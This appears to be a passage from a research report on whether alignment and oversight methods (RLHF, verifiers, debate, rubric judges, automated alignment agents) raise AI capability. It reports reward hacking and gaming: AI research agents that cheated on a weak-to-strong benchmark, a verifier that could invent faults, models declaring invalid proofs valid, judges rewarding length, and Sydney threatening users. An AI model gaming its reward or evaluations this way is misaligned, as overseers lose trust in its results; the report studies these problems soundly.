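| Everyday common sense (HellaSwag) | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

Adding pretraining text worked well for restoring reading comprehension and translation scores, but poorly for DROP. Results were better when the prompt included worked examples, with reading comprehension recovering completely and DROP coming within two points of GPT-3. Most of the loss on DROP had appeared when the model learned from example answers, so the reinforcement learning that followed was not the main cause. Without the pretraining text, raising the drift penalty, β, to a hundred times its usual value did not restore the lost scores in tests on the 1.3-billion-parameter model.

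A month after InstructGPT, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic reported that whether RLHF raised or lowered a model's test scores depended on the model's size. They trained seven models, from 13 million to 52 billion weights. Crowdworkers chatted with the largest and picked the more helpful of two replies, or, in separate conversations, tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply. The team then tested the models on question answering, common sense and story completion. RLHF lowered the average scores of the small models, severely in some cases. It raised the average scores of the 13- and 52-billion-weight models, which improved on every test except one on trivia.

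It is unclear why size mattered. One possible reason is that the comparisons were mostly of answers from 52-billion-parameter models, so they suited large models better than small ones. Bai and colleagues warn that alignment work on small models alone could mislead people about large ones. Askell and colleagues had seen the same reversal between small and large models with prompting.

The gains for the large models were modest. The crowdworkers had little expertise in programming and the comparisons contained hardly any code, yet RLHF improved the largest model's programming, even when the model had up to a hundred attempts at each problem. A good prompt without any training did slightly better than RLHF, which suggests that RLHF was again bringing out ability the model already had.

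Bai and colleagues also retrained their models about once a week on fresh comparisons, and people clearly preferred the retrained models, even when the amount of data was the same. But the researchers expected diminishing returns once answers became good, because good answers are harder to tell apart. The reward model's accuracy fell from 74 percent on early answers to 67 percent on the latest. A lab that begins a hold today starts with models that have already been through many such rounds, so the jump from GPT-3 to InstructGPT is a poor guide to what another year of better feedback would add.

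RLHF is now one of several stages of post-training. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, places it between learning from examples and reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the latter as the dominant approach for reasoning models and agents. Some developers still finish with RLHF. The open recipe *Rufus-Air* (2026) does so with prompts from a public dataset that Anthropic collected for helpfulness and harmlessness.

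### How much RLHF sped up AI

In early 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Christiano published a defence of his work on RLHF. Oliver Habryka, who runs the web forum LessWrong, replied that the work had greatly sped up AI development. Their exchange is still the most detailed attempt to estimate the size of that effect.

Christiano argued that RLHF was not yet very important to AI companies' revenue. He thought that training on good examples worked nearly as well, and that cruder fixes could make up much of the difference. He also argued that other people would have developed RLHF anyway as it became more valuable. He added that capability advances from safety work should be a small share of all progress, and that delaying progress now tends to make it faster later.

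Habryka found this baffling so soon after ChatGPT, which he considered GPT-3 with RLHF and little else. He argued that earlier chatbots had failed commercially because they said offensive or bizarre things, and that RLHF removed this barrier to mass products by giving companies fine control over what a model would say. Christiano replied that the underlying model had improved a lot since GPT-3, and that ChatGPT took off because it was an easy-to-use conversational assistant released when the public had not noticed how good language models had become. He thought people would have noticed soon anyway, at the latest when GPT-4 appeared.

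On the published numbers, RLHF had a clear advantage over training on examples alone, and Christiano's description of the latter as working "nearly as well" probably understates it. In 73 percent of comparisons, contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of a 175-billion-parameter model trained only on examples. This evidence is limited, though. Christiano was thinking of two later OpenAI models, one trained on examples and the other with RLHF, and had seen real but modest differences between them. Raters' preferences also don't measure sales, and a company without RLHF could have bought far more than 13,000 examples.

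Christiano's claim that others would have developed RLHF is better supported. His 2017 paper credits earlier researchers with using the same basic approach on simpler problems. Ziegler and colleagues note that Böhm and others independently trained a summariser in 2019 using a reward model learned from human ratings. Habryka replied that no capabilities-focused lab had built its own RLHF system between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, except Anthropic, whose founders included many of the same people. That gap was about two and a half years, though he wrote one and a half, which understates his case. Somebody would very likely have built such a system eventually, but any estimate of acceleration depends on how much later, and neither man had a way to measure that.

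In February 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot in its search engine Bing. The chatbot, which became known as Sydney, was soon threatening and insulting users. The pseudonymous writer Gwern guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Habryka took it as a natural experiment in building a chatbot with the next best method after RLHF, and he judged the result "economically unviable".

Comparing Sydney with ChatGPT is a weak experiment, because people were guessing at how Sydney was trained and the two differed in other ways. Sydney could search the web, and users were deliberately planting pages for it to find. Another participant pointed out that Sydney repeated itself in ways that older models trained without RLHF did not, which suggests that Microsoft had trained it badly. Gwern did make one point that helps Habryka's case. Average scores on non-adversarial tests may reveal little about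 how a chatbot behaves when thousands of people are trying to break it, and that behaviour can decide whether a company is willing to sell it.

Habryka estimated that ChatGPT led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. When Christiano challenged this, Habryka guessed that total investment in 2023 would be $200 billion to $500 billion, that such totals vary by about half from year to year, and that the success of particular products explains about half of that variation. By these guesses, products would explain $50 billion to $125 billion of investment, and ChatGPT would account for 8 to 20 percent of that. This share seems reasonable for the most successful AI product of its time. But Habryka made these guesses after he had named the $10 billion figure, so they are a check on whether it is plausible and not independent evidence for it. One commenter thought the estimate of total investment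 was far too high, and guessed about $50 billion for the major companies together.

Once Christiano saw how broadly Habryka was defining investment, he was probably happy to accept the figure of $10 billion, a 2 to 5 percent increase in investment. He guessed that such an increase would bring forward artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of what people can, by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. Overall, he estimated that the ChatGPT release brought AGI forward by one to four weeks.

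Habryka estimated a speedup of eight to sixteen weeks, compared with Christiano's one or two. He thought each new dollar would speed up AGI three to five times as much as the average dollar, because more of it would go directly towards AGI. Multiplying Christiano's estimate by that factor gives three to ten weeks. The rest of Habryka's estimate must come from his other assumptions, mainly a small chance that ChatGPT had greatly intensified the race between Google and Microsoft. Neither man had data on how investment turns into progress, and Habryka said he was hugely uncertain about the factor.

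Both ranges estimate the effect of ChatGPT as a whole, not of RLHF alone. Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, which would make its share at least four to eight weeks. Christiano thought the effect would have been very similar without RLHF, so on his view its share of the one to four weeks is small. Most of their disagreement about RLHF is over what fraction of ChatGPT's impact it caused. The evidence on that fraction is the InstructGPT comparison, Sydney, and two people's impressions of a few chatbots.

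Christiano later added a footnote with a much smaller number. He would "wildly guess" that his own work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent in that period, and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. The two guesses are consistent, since 0.3 percent of three and a half years is about four days. Both cover only Christiano's own work, which included early language-model training as well as RLHF, so people who quote "a few days" as the effect of RLHF are misusing the figure.

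The estimates in weeks also depend on money going into training larger models. Extra money could not speed up AI in that way while a hold stopped such training. The gain that Ouyang's contractors saw did not require a larger model, so a lab could pursue similar gains throughout the hold.

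## How better reward models and scalable oversight raise performance

RLHF can correct only the mistakes the judge detects, so a better judge, whether a person or a model, can improve the model being trained. The improvement depends mostly on how many wrong answers the judge still accepts.

### What a better verifier is worth

Suppose a model gets a type of question right 20 percent of the time. It writes 16 answers, a verifier accepts or rejects each one, and the user receives one of the accepted answers at random. The verifier accepts 90 percent of right answers, but also 30 percent of wrong ones. Out of every 100 answers, it accepts 18 of the 20 right ones and 24 of the 80 wrong ones, so the user gets a right answer 18 times in 42, or about 43 percent of the time. Now suppose researchers improve the verifier until it accepts only 5 percent of wrong answers. It then accepts 18 right answers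 and 4 wrong ones out of every 100, and the user gets a right answer about 82 percent of the time.

The general rule is

new odds = old odds × (t / f)

where t is the share of right answers the verifier accepts, f is the share of wrong answers it accepts, and the odds are the number of right answers for each wrong one. The looser verifier triples the odds, and the stricter one multiplies them by 18. Accepting every right answer would help much less. With f still at 30 percent, it would raise the result from 43 to only 45 percent. Judges therefore gain most from learning to find faults. The 16 attempts matter mainly because the verifier needs something to accept, and even then the stricter one rejects all 16 about 2 percent of the time.

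So far the gain depends on running the verifier and takes 16 times the usual computing. To train this gain into the weights, the lab collects accepted answers to thousands of questions and trains the model to write answers like them. Reinforcement learning with the verifier's verdict as the reward has much the same effect. If the model copied the accepted answers perfectly, it would be right 82 percent of the time on its first attempt, without the verifier. A second round would raise that to 99 percent. Real training falls short because no model copies perfectly and some questions are much harder than others.

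By the same arithmetic, a poor verifier gets there too, but more slowly. The looser one takes the model from 43 percent to 69 percent in a second round and 87 percent in a third. But this assumes that the verifier's mistakes are random. Suppose instead that a verifier rejects every wrong answer except those with an invented citation, which it always accepts, and that 8 percent of the model's answers initially contain one. This verifier accepts only a tenth of wrong answers overall, far fewer than the looser one. One round of training takes the model to 69 percent. Accuracy then falls to 67 percent after the second round and 65 percent after the third, because the verifier accepts every invented citation but rejects a tenth of right answers, which slowly teaches the model to invent citations.

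Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, tested the effect of better feedback while holding the rest of the training fixed. They trained simulated robots on comparisons from four artificial teachers, each reliable on only part of the task. A walking robot ended with an average reward of 259 when the system chose teachers at random, and 890 when it always chose the teacher who knew most about the question. On a simpler balancing task, the average rose from 396 to 756, though results varied a lot between runs. These gains are roughly an upper limit, because no real lab knows exactly which rater is best at each question. The researchers, both then at a safety centre in Berkeley, expected progress on reward models to reduce risk on balance, but acknowledged in an appendix that it might also hasten dangerous AI.

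### Oversight methods from 2018 to 2024

Most of the early methods came from safety researchers who wanted to supervise AI more capable than themselves. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes debate, a method in which two AI systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements until a human judge picks a winner. Training rewards each system for winning. The method works only if it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. For example, if one debater recommends Bali for a holiday, the other can object that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and the judge has to settle only that point. The paper also proves that, with perfect play, a judge limited to quick computations could use debate to settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

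The debate experiment used images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of each image, and with random pixels it named the right digit 59.4 percent of the time. Its accuracy rose to 88.9 percent when two programs that could see the whole image took turns choosing the pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. With four pixels, accuracy rose from 48.2 to 85.2 percent. Debate only helped the judge catch up with what the debaters could already see, though people have described the result as a capability gain. An ordinary classifier that sees the whole digit does better than 89 percent, and the researchers did not train a model on the judge's verdicts.

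More recent evidence on debate is mixed. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, while listening to a single expert argue for one answer brought no such gain. Weaker AI models mostly gained nothing from judging debates, and some became less accurate. The result for AI judges matters for performance because they give most of the verdicts used in training.

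*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) had already replaced human judgements of harm with an AI's. The team at Anthropic started with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it requests designed to provoke harmful replies. The model criticised each reply under a written principle and rewrote it, sometimes several times under different principles. The team then trained the model on the rewrites. Next, the model compared pairs of replies under the principles, and these comparisons were combined with human comparisons for helpfulness to train a reward model for reinforcement learning. At any given level of helpfulness, crowdworkers found the resulting assistant less harmful than one trained on human labels of harm.

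The project aimed to improve safety and did not test whether the assistant had become better at difficult work. It contributed know-how to capability work by showing that a lab could change what it rewards by editing about ten written principles, without collecting tens of thousands of new labels, and that large models judged better when they reasoned before choosing. Both ideas are central to the reward methods of 2025 and 2026.

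Step-by-step reward models were meant from the start to improve both capability and alignment. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) wanted to improve mathematical reasoning, and also to reward reasoning that people endorse rather than just a lucky result. OpenAI paid people to mark about 800,000 individual steps in model-written solutions as right, wrong or neutral. A reward model learned to predict these marks, and it scored a whole solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step was correct. A solution with ten steps, each 95 percent likely to be right, would score about 0.6.

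The team then had a model write many solutions to each problem and kept the one with the highest score. This method solved 78.2 percent of 500 competition problems and 72.9 percent of 234 newer questions from school examinations and competitions. On the newer questions, choosing solutions with a reward model trained only on final answers solved 63.8 percent, and taking the most common answer solved 61.3 percent. Lightman's team described the result as a negative alignment tax.

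That description is fair for performance, but not for Leike's other kinds of tax. Computers can check final answers in mathematics at almost no cost, while 800,000 human labels are a substantial development cost. The experiment also compared two ways of training a reward model, and the team deliberately did not use reinforcement learning on the model that wrote the solutions. Later researchers removed much of the labeling cost. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes their method, which completes a solution many times from a given step and treats the step as sound if the completions often reach the right answer. This requires a known answer, so it is little help with work that is hard to check.

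OpenAI's scalable oversight team turned to a harder task, reviewing code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model called CriticGPT to write criticisms for human reviewers. Contractors first inserted subtle bugs into code from ChatGPT and recorded them, so the team knew what a critic should find. The contractors then ranked criticisms of the code, and the team used RLHF to train CriticGPT to write the kind they preferred. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than experienced contractors, who spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. The team roughly estimated that matching CriticGPT's performance by pretraining alone would have taken 30 times as much computing. That figure covers only one narrow task, but finding bugs is useful to customers and, as the team acknowledges, potentially to attackers.

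The team also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless. Where the critic flagged a problem, contractors agreed in 24 percent of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without the critic's help, a second contractor marked down only 6 percent of such answers. ChatGPT's training had evidently been rewarding some bad answers. But McAleese's team did not retrain ChatGPT on the corrected ratings, because a proper comparison was too expensive. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better models, and warned that critics could introduce consistent biases. In the invented-citation example, a bias of that kind gave training the opposite of its intended effect.

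### Judges that reason, and judges with rubrics

A traditional reward model scores an answer immediately. Since 2025, many researchers have used language models that write an assessment before giving a score, which *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) calls generative reward models. These models can use more compute on difficult answers than on easy ones. Much of this work openly aims to raise capability. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, presents the method in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) as a way to get better performance from reinforcement learning on many kinds of task.

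*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) compared ordinary and reasoning judges on tasks whose answers no program can check. Models trained with an ordinary judge received rising scores from it, while their scores from a stronger "gold-standard" judge began to fall. Models trained with a reasoning judge also scored well with the gold-standard judge. Better judging therefore improved work that is hard to check, at least as scored by the best available AI judge. Two AI judges can share a blind spot, so people might have rated the work lower.

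A judge can also do better if someone tells it what to look for. A rubric is a list of criteria for a particular question, each with a weight. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, use the reward

r = Σ wⱼvⱼ / W

where wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, vⱼ is 1 if the judge finds that the answer meets it and 0 if not, and W is the sum of the positive weights. Suppose a rubric for a question about chest pain gives 5 points for advising emergency care, 3 for asking about current medicines and −4 for recommending a wrong dose. An answer that advises emergency care but gets a dose wrong earns (5 − 4)/8, or 0.125.

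Rubrics resemble Constitutional AI's principles, but their main use is to extend reinforcement learning beyond mathematics and code. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) says that programs cannot verify answers for the vast majority of real-world tasks. Typical examples are tasks in medicine and law. Experts can judge such work, but they are slow and expensive.

The quality of the judge affects how much training improves a model. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model on the same medical rubrics with five different AI judges. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, the untrained model scored 0.257 and the trained ones scored between 0.296 and 0.339, so the gain with the best judge was about twice the gain with the worst. The developer's own post-trained version of the model scored 0.307.

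Some judges also rewarded length. The table gives scores on 1,000 HealthBench questions with a tight limit on how long answers could be.

| Judge used in training | Score | Answers that hit the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 0.266 | 4.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.208 | 97.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.296 | 42.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.310 | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.317 | 76.4% |
| GPT-4o mini, with a penalty for length | 0.314 | 0.2% |

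With gpt-oss-120b as the judge, nearly every answer reached the length limit and the model scored worse than before training. With GPT-4o mini, a simple length penalty stopped the overlong answers and raised the score slightly.

Liu and colleagues then combined two judges. Averaging their scores did not beat using the better judge alone. But the trained model reached 0.364 when the team gave more weight to the more certain judge and ignored answers on which the two strongly disagreed. This agrees with the arithmetic above, since discarding those answers removes many of the false acceptances.

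GPT-4o mini graded HealthBench and was also one of the training judges, which weakens those scores as evidence. The team's science results are more convincing because they come from GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions with known answers. Models trained with a single judge scored between 34.5 and 40.6 percent, depending on the judge, and the model trained with the combined judges scored 41.2 percent. The gain over the best single judge is small, but the spread between single judges suggests that better judging during training on open-ended questions also improves performance on questions with fixed answers.

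However, Plesner and colleagues found that the most accurate judge is often not the best one to train with. They trained small models on medical, legal and financial rubrics, using judges selected from 52 candidates, and had three frontier models grade the results. One judge, gpt-oss-20b, agreed with the frontier models more closely than Grok 4.20 did, but the model trained with it scored 0.37 on HealthBench, compared with 0.46 for the model trained with Grok. Gemma 4 26B, an open model, produced on average 95 percent of the improvement from the best judge in each test. It cost about 45 cents per thousand tasks, compared with $133 for Claude Opus 4.6, one of the frontier graders.

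The two projects conflict less than they seem to. If a judge's mistakes are fairly random, training averages them out, as it did with the looser verifier in the worked example. Measures of agreement count mistakes but don't show whether a model could learn to exploit them. Very weak judges still did harm in Plesner's experiments, and one left the smallest model well below its untrained score. The team could not afford to train with the frontier graders, so nobody knows whether a much better judge would have produced a much better model. For routine professional questions, though, a lab on a capability hold may get most of the gain from the first improvements to its judges.

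An AI judge that only reads an answer can miscount words or overlook a formatting rule. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) lets the judge run short programs to check mechanical requirements and assess the rest by reasoning. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) turns a small sample of expert judgements into a rubric that an AI judge can apply at scale. Training with this rubric improved a model that rewrites search queries, even when it was scored by AI judges not used in the training. The experiment covers only one dataset, but it suggests that a few hours of an expert's time could improve a model in a specialised field.

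### Verifiers that look for flaws in proofs

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) is the clearest case of better oversight accompanying high performance on work that is hard to check. A program can compare a numerical answer with the correct one, but it can't check a proof in ordinary language this way. A model can also reach a correct number through bad reasoning. The DeepSeek team found that models trained only on final answers often wrote invalid proofs and then declared them valid.

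The team began by having mathematicians grade model-written proofs of competition problems: 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. It trained a verifier to list the faults in a proof and then predict the grade, with the reward

R = 1 − |s′ − s|

where s′ is the verifier's grade and s the mathematician's. This left a loophole. On a bad proof, the verifier could earn full marks by giving a low grade and inventing the faults. So the team trained another model to check whether the faults were real, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the result. The average quality of its criticisms, as that checking model scored them, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its grades stayed just as accurate. Irving and colleagues had foreseen the problem in 2018, when they wrote that claimed flaws may have flaws of their own.

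The verifier then became the reward model for a proof writer. The writer also had to criticise and grade its own proof, and its reward was 0.76 times the verifier's grade for the proof plus 0.24 times the quality of the self-assessment. A model that writes a worthless proof receives up to 0.24 for accurately explaining why it is worthless, and nothing for grading it as perfect. Safety researchers have long wanted training that rewards models for admitting mistakes. DeepSeek adopted it because a model that can find its own errors can fix them before submitting the proof.

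As the proofs improved, mathematicians found it harder to spot their errors. The team had the verifier examine each new proof many times and counted a fault as real if most of several further checks confirmed it. In spot checks, the results agreed well with expert opinion. This procedure replaced human grading entirely in the last two rounds of training, so human time no longer limited how far the loop could run.

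The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, an American competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded these proofs, whereas most rubric results were graded by another AI. The model used a great deal of computing at the time of use to reach these scores. For each problem, it wrote 64 proofs, produced 64 criticisms of each, and revised the best ones for up to 16 rounds. The scores also partly reflect the strength of DeepSeek's base model, so they do not isolate the verifier's contribution.

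Shao's team said it aimed to make mathematical AI more capable, but nearly every part of its system has a counterpart in oversight research, including the critic that explains its objections and the reward for honest self-assessment. A safety team that spent a capability hold building a verifier for long arguments could end up with much the same system.

### AI agents that improve oversight methods

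During a hold, AI agents would probably do much of the oversight research. The best-studied example concerns weak-to-strong training, which OpenAI introduced in 2023 as a model of people supervising AI more capable than themselves. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, took a small model as a stand-in for the human supervisor and trained a much stronger model on its error-prone answers. They measured success as

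gap recovered = (s − w) / (c − w)

where w is the weak supervisor's score, s is the score of the strong model it trained, and c is what the strong model scores after training on correct answers. If the supervisor scores 60, the trained model 75 and the ceiling is 90, training has recovered half the gap.

When a GPT-2-level model supervised GPT-4 on language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the two models. Adding a loss term that encouraged GPT-4 to make confident predictions raised this to nearly 80 percent. Results were much worse for reward modelling, the task closest to RLHF. The method was meant to draw out what the strong model already knew, and the ceiling c represents that knowledge. A better score therefore counts as elicitation, though it could still make a model much more useful. "Weak-to-Strong Generalization" notes that the method would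 make aligning existing models more convenient.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) tested nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 on the same problem. Two human researchers had spent seven days improving earlier methods and recovered 23 percent of the performance gap between two small open models. After five more days and 800 combined hours of work, the agents had recovered 97 percent, for about $18,000. Their best method also recovered 94 percent on mathematics and 47 percent on coding, tasks they had not worked on.

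But when the team applied the method to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, it found no statistically significant improvement. The agents had probably exploited quirks of the small models and their data. Some agents also cheated. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it told the strong model to choose that answer without consulting its teacher. The researchers caught and disqualified such entries. They had picked this research problem because it has a single objective score, so the experiment shows little about tasks that nobody can easily check, but it suggests that an oversight method can improve very quickly wherever such a score exists.

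*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes a later project with a broader target, in which agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 designed post-training methods to reduce ten known faults, including deception and a tendency to flatter users. The best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and could outperform the initial ideas of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Success meant fewer failures, which a lab could achieve without making its model any better at its work.

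Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, including Geoffrey Irving, doubt that automated research will work as well on harder questions. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that training removes the mistakes human reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Agents would therefore need training on vague research tasks that are hard to supervise, and scalable oversight is one of the two leading candidates for how to do that. If the training succeeded, they would very likely be better at other kinds of research too.

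### Where a better judge adds little

A better judge may add little when a program can already check the answer. Lightman and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on school mathematics, where Uesato and others found similar error rates whether they rewarded correct steps or correct final answers. The exception is work where a right answer can hide bad reasoning, as in DeepSeek's proofs. But on harder mathematics, Lightman's own step-by-step judge did better even though a computer could check every final answer.

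A judge that only blocks bad outputs does not raise performance. It can stop a model from explaining how to make a weapon, but it doesn't give the user a better answer. Using such a judge as the only reward can make the model worse. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023), a model trained purely on AI judgements under a general principle, with no reward for helpfulness, became steadily less helpful as training continued. Crowdworkers eventually rated it lower on harmlessness too, because they were instructed to penalise evasive replies.

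The model's latent ability still limits performance. The model in the worked example had a 20 percent chance of solving each question. A different model might also average 20 percent by always solving a fifth of the questions and never solving the rest. On the questions it never solves, all 16 answers are wrong, and even the stricter verifier would accept at least one of them 56 percent of the time. Shao's team saw a milder version of this limit. When their model failed to solve a competition problem, it could usually identify the real flaws in its proof but could not repair them.

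However, a judge can help even when the model rarely solves a problem. Lightman and colleagues report that their reward model regularly picked out correct solutions to problems that the model being judged solved in only a few percent of attempts.

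## Alignment work that lowers capability or leaves it unchanged

Some alignment work makes a model worse at ordinary tasks, although better feedback usually makes it more useful. Carelessly training a model to refuse harmful requests, for example, can badly damage its reasoning. Work on evaluations, interpretability and theory doesn't itself produce a stronger model, though the findings sometimes help people who are building one. Researchers have measured the damage from alignment training fairly well, but they have hardly measured how much these findings help to build stronger models.

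### Measuring a tax or a gain

The usual measure compares a model's scores on general tests before and after safety training. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define the alignment tax as

tax = Φ(θ₀) − Φ(θₛ)

where Φ is the score on a set of general tests, θ₀ is the model before safety training and θₛ is the model after it. If the score falls from 70 to 65, the tax is 5 points. If it rises to 72, the tax is −2, which is a capability gain. This covers only what Leike calls the performance tax, and only for skills that the tests include.

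*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines the tax slightly differently, counting any rise in the score as a tax of zero. That suits a team trying to eliminate losses, but an inspector enforcing a capability hold would need the first definition, because the second doesn't show gains.

Most experiments also score ordinary attempts, so a drop may be a loss of elicited performance that leaves latent ability intact.

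In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) ask safety researchers to report two numbers for every new method: how much it improves safety and how much it improves general capability. Two researchers might improve the safety of the same model equally, while only one of them also makes it more capable. Hendrycks and Mazeika call this extra gain a "capabilities externality", which is much the same as capability spillover. Its effect on total risk is unclear, since a more capable model has fewer accidents but can do more harm. Hendrycks and Mazeika therefore ask researchers to improve the balance between safety and capability, and ask the more cautious ones to avoid raising capability at all.

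Their example is anomaly detection, in which a model flags inputs unlike anything in its training data. More accurate image classifiers tend to be better at it, but some methods improve detection without improving accuracy. Similarly, in work on truthfulness, they would rather researchers worked on honesty and calibration than taught models more facts, because learning more facts makes a model more capable. A calibrated model is right about 70 percent of the time when it is 70 percent confident.

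A method that greatly improves safety and slightly improves capability passes Hendrycks and Mazeika's test for a better balance between the two, but it still raises capability, so passing the test would not be enough to keep a hold. They also argue that safety researchers needn't advance capability themselves, because the rest of the field will do so and safety researchers can study the results. That argument doesn't apply during a hold, because the rest of the field has stopped.

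### Which safety scores rise with capability

Two years later both men helped to test how far common safety benchmarks merely track capability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, first gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score. They took the models' results on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and common sense, put the tests on a common scale, and computed

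capability of model i = Σ wⱼzᵢⱼ

where zᵢⱼ is model i's result on test j and wⱼ is the test's weight. They chose the weights by principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum that spreads the models out most. This one number captured about 71 percent of the variation in the test results.

They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and measured how well the rankings agreed:

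ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models. The correlation ranges from −100 percent for exactly reversed rankings to 100 percent for identical ones. With four models, swapping one neighbouring pair lowers it from 100 to 80 percent. The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another, and Ren's team treated anything below 40 percent as low.

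| What the safety benchmark tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Questions about long texts (QuALITY) | 88.8% |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics (ETHICS) | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81.2% |
| Quality of conversation (MT-Bench) | 78.7% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA) | 77.7% |
| Equal treatment in decisions about people (Discrim-Eval) | 33.2% |
| Calibration (RMS calibration error) | 20.1% |
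| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −31.4% |
| Not repeating the user's opinion back (sycophancy) | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons (WMDP) | −87.5% |

The team reversed some scores so that higher always means safer, so a negative figure means that more capable models did worse. Scores on about half the benchmarks were closely correlated with capability, and the researchers warn that a company could train a larger model and advertise its higher scores as progress on safety, which they call safetywashing.

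It is hard to guess in advance which benchmarks will track capability. Two measures of calibration gave opposite results, although both are meant to show whether a model's confidence is justified. The Brier score, which is better when lower, is the sum of two parts:

Brier score = E[(p − c)²] + E[p(1 − p)]

where c is the model's stated confidence and p is how often it is right at that confidence. The first part is the calibration error, and the second gets smaller as a model becomes more accurate. Take one model that is always 60 percent confident and right 60 percent of the time, and another for which both figures are 90 percent. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first scores 0.24 and the second 0.09. Across chat models the Brier score had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1 percent for the root-mean-square calibration error, which uses only the first part.

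More capable models tend to score better on certain safety tests, but these correlations don't show that training a model to do better on those tests makes it more capable. A lab might raise a model's TruthfulQA score by teaching it to avoid a few hundred popular myths, which would do almost nothing for its mathematical ability.

Ren and colleagues go too far when they conclude that many scalable oversight methods are repackaged capability work. Their evidence is the correlations for GPQA and QuALITY, two sets of questions that researchers use in oversight experiments. Their analysis uses the model's own accuracy as the score, whereas an oversight experiment measures how much help a person or weaker model needs to judge the answers. Oversight work can raise performance, as DeepSeek's proof verifier suggests, but these two correlations don't show that it does.

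The analysis also covers only models from 2024 and earlier, before reasoning models were common, and newer work has not settled whether the pattern still holds. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) reviewed 373 studies in *EvalSafetyGap* and still described the link between capability scores and safety robustness as "under-characterized", largely because organisations test safety in incompatible ways.

### What safety training costs

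RLHF lowered InstructGPT's scores on standard tests, an early example of an alignment tax. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) tracked such losses during training, using OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model, and Anthropic's public comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. In each round the model wrote several answers to every prompt, a reward model picked the best, and the team trained the model on those. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension kept getting worse. Common sense improved at first and then declined, so whether a lab reported a gain or a loss on that test would have depended on when it stopped training.

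The team tried many ways to prevent the damage, including smaller changes to the weights and penalties for moving away from the starting model. All reduced the damage but also lowered the reward somewhat. Averaging the weights from before and after RLHF gave nearly the best compromise, and using different averages for different layers improved on it. Mixing in old pretraining text did worse than averaging on two of three groups of tests, even with four times as much pretraining text as RLHF data.

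Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, can lose far more. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with s1.1-32B, a version of the open model Qwen that other researchers had trained to reason. They trained it for five passes on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals, using either DirectRefusal, which includes a short, fixed piece of reasoning with each refusal, or SafeChain, which includes long chains of thought.

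| Model | Average on three reasoning tests | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before reasoning training | 40.8 | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B, after reasoning training | 63.4 | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B with DirectRefusal | 32.5 | 0.8% |
| s1.1-32B with SafeChain | 56.3 | 30.8% |

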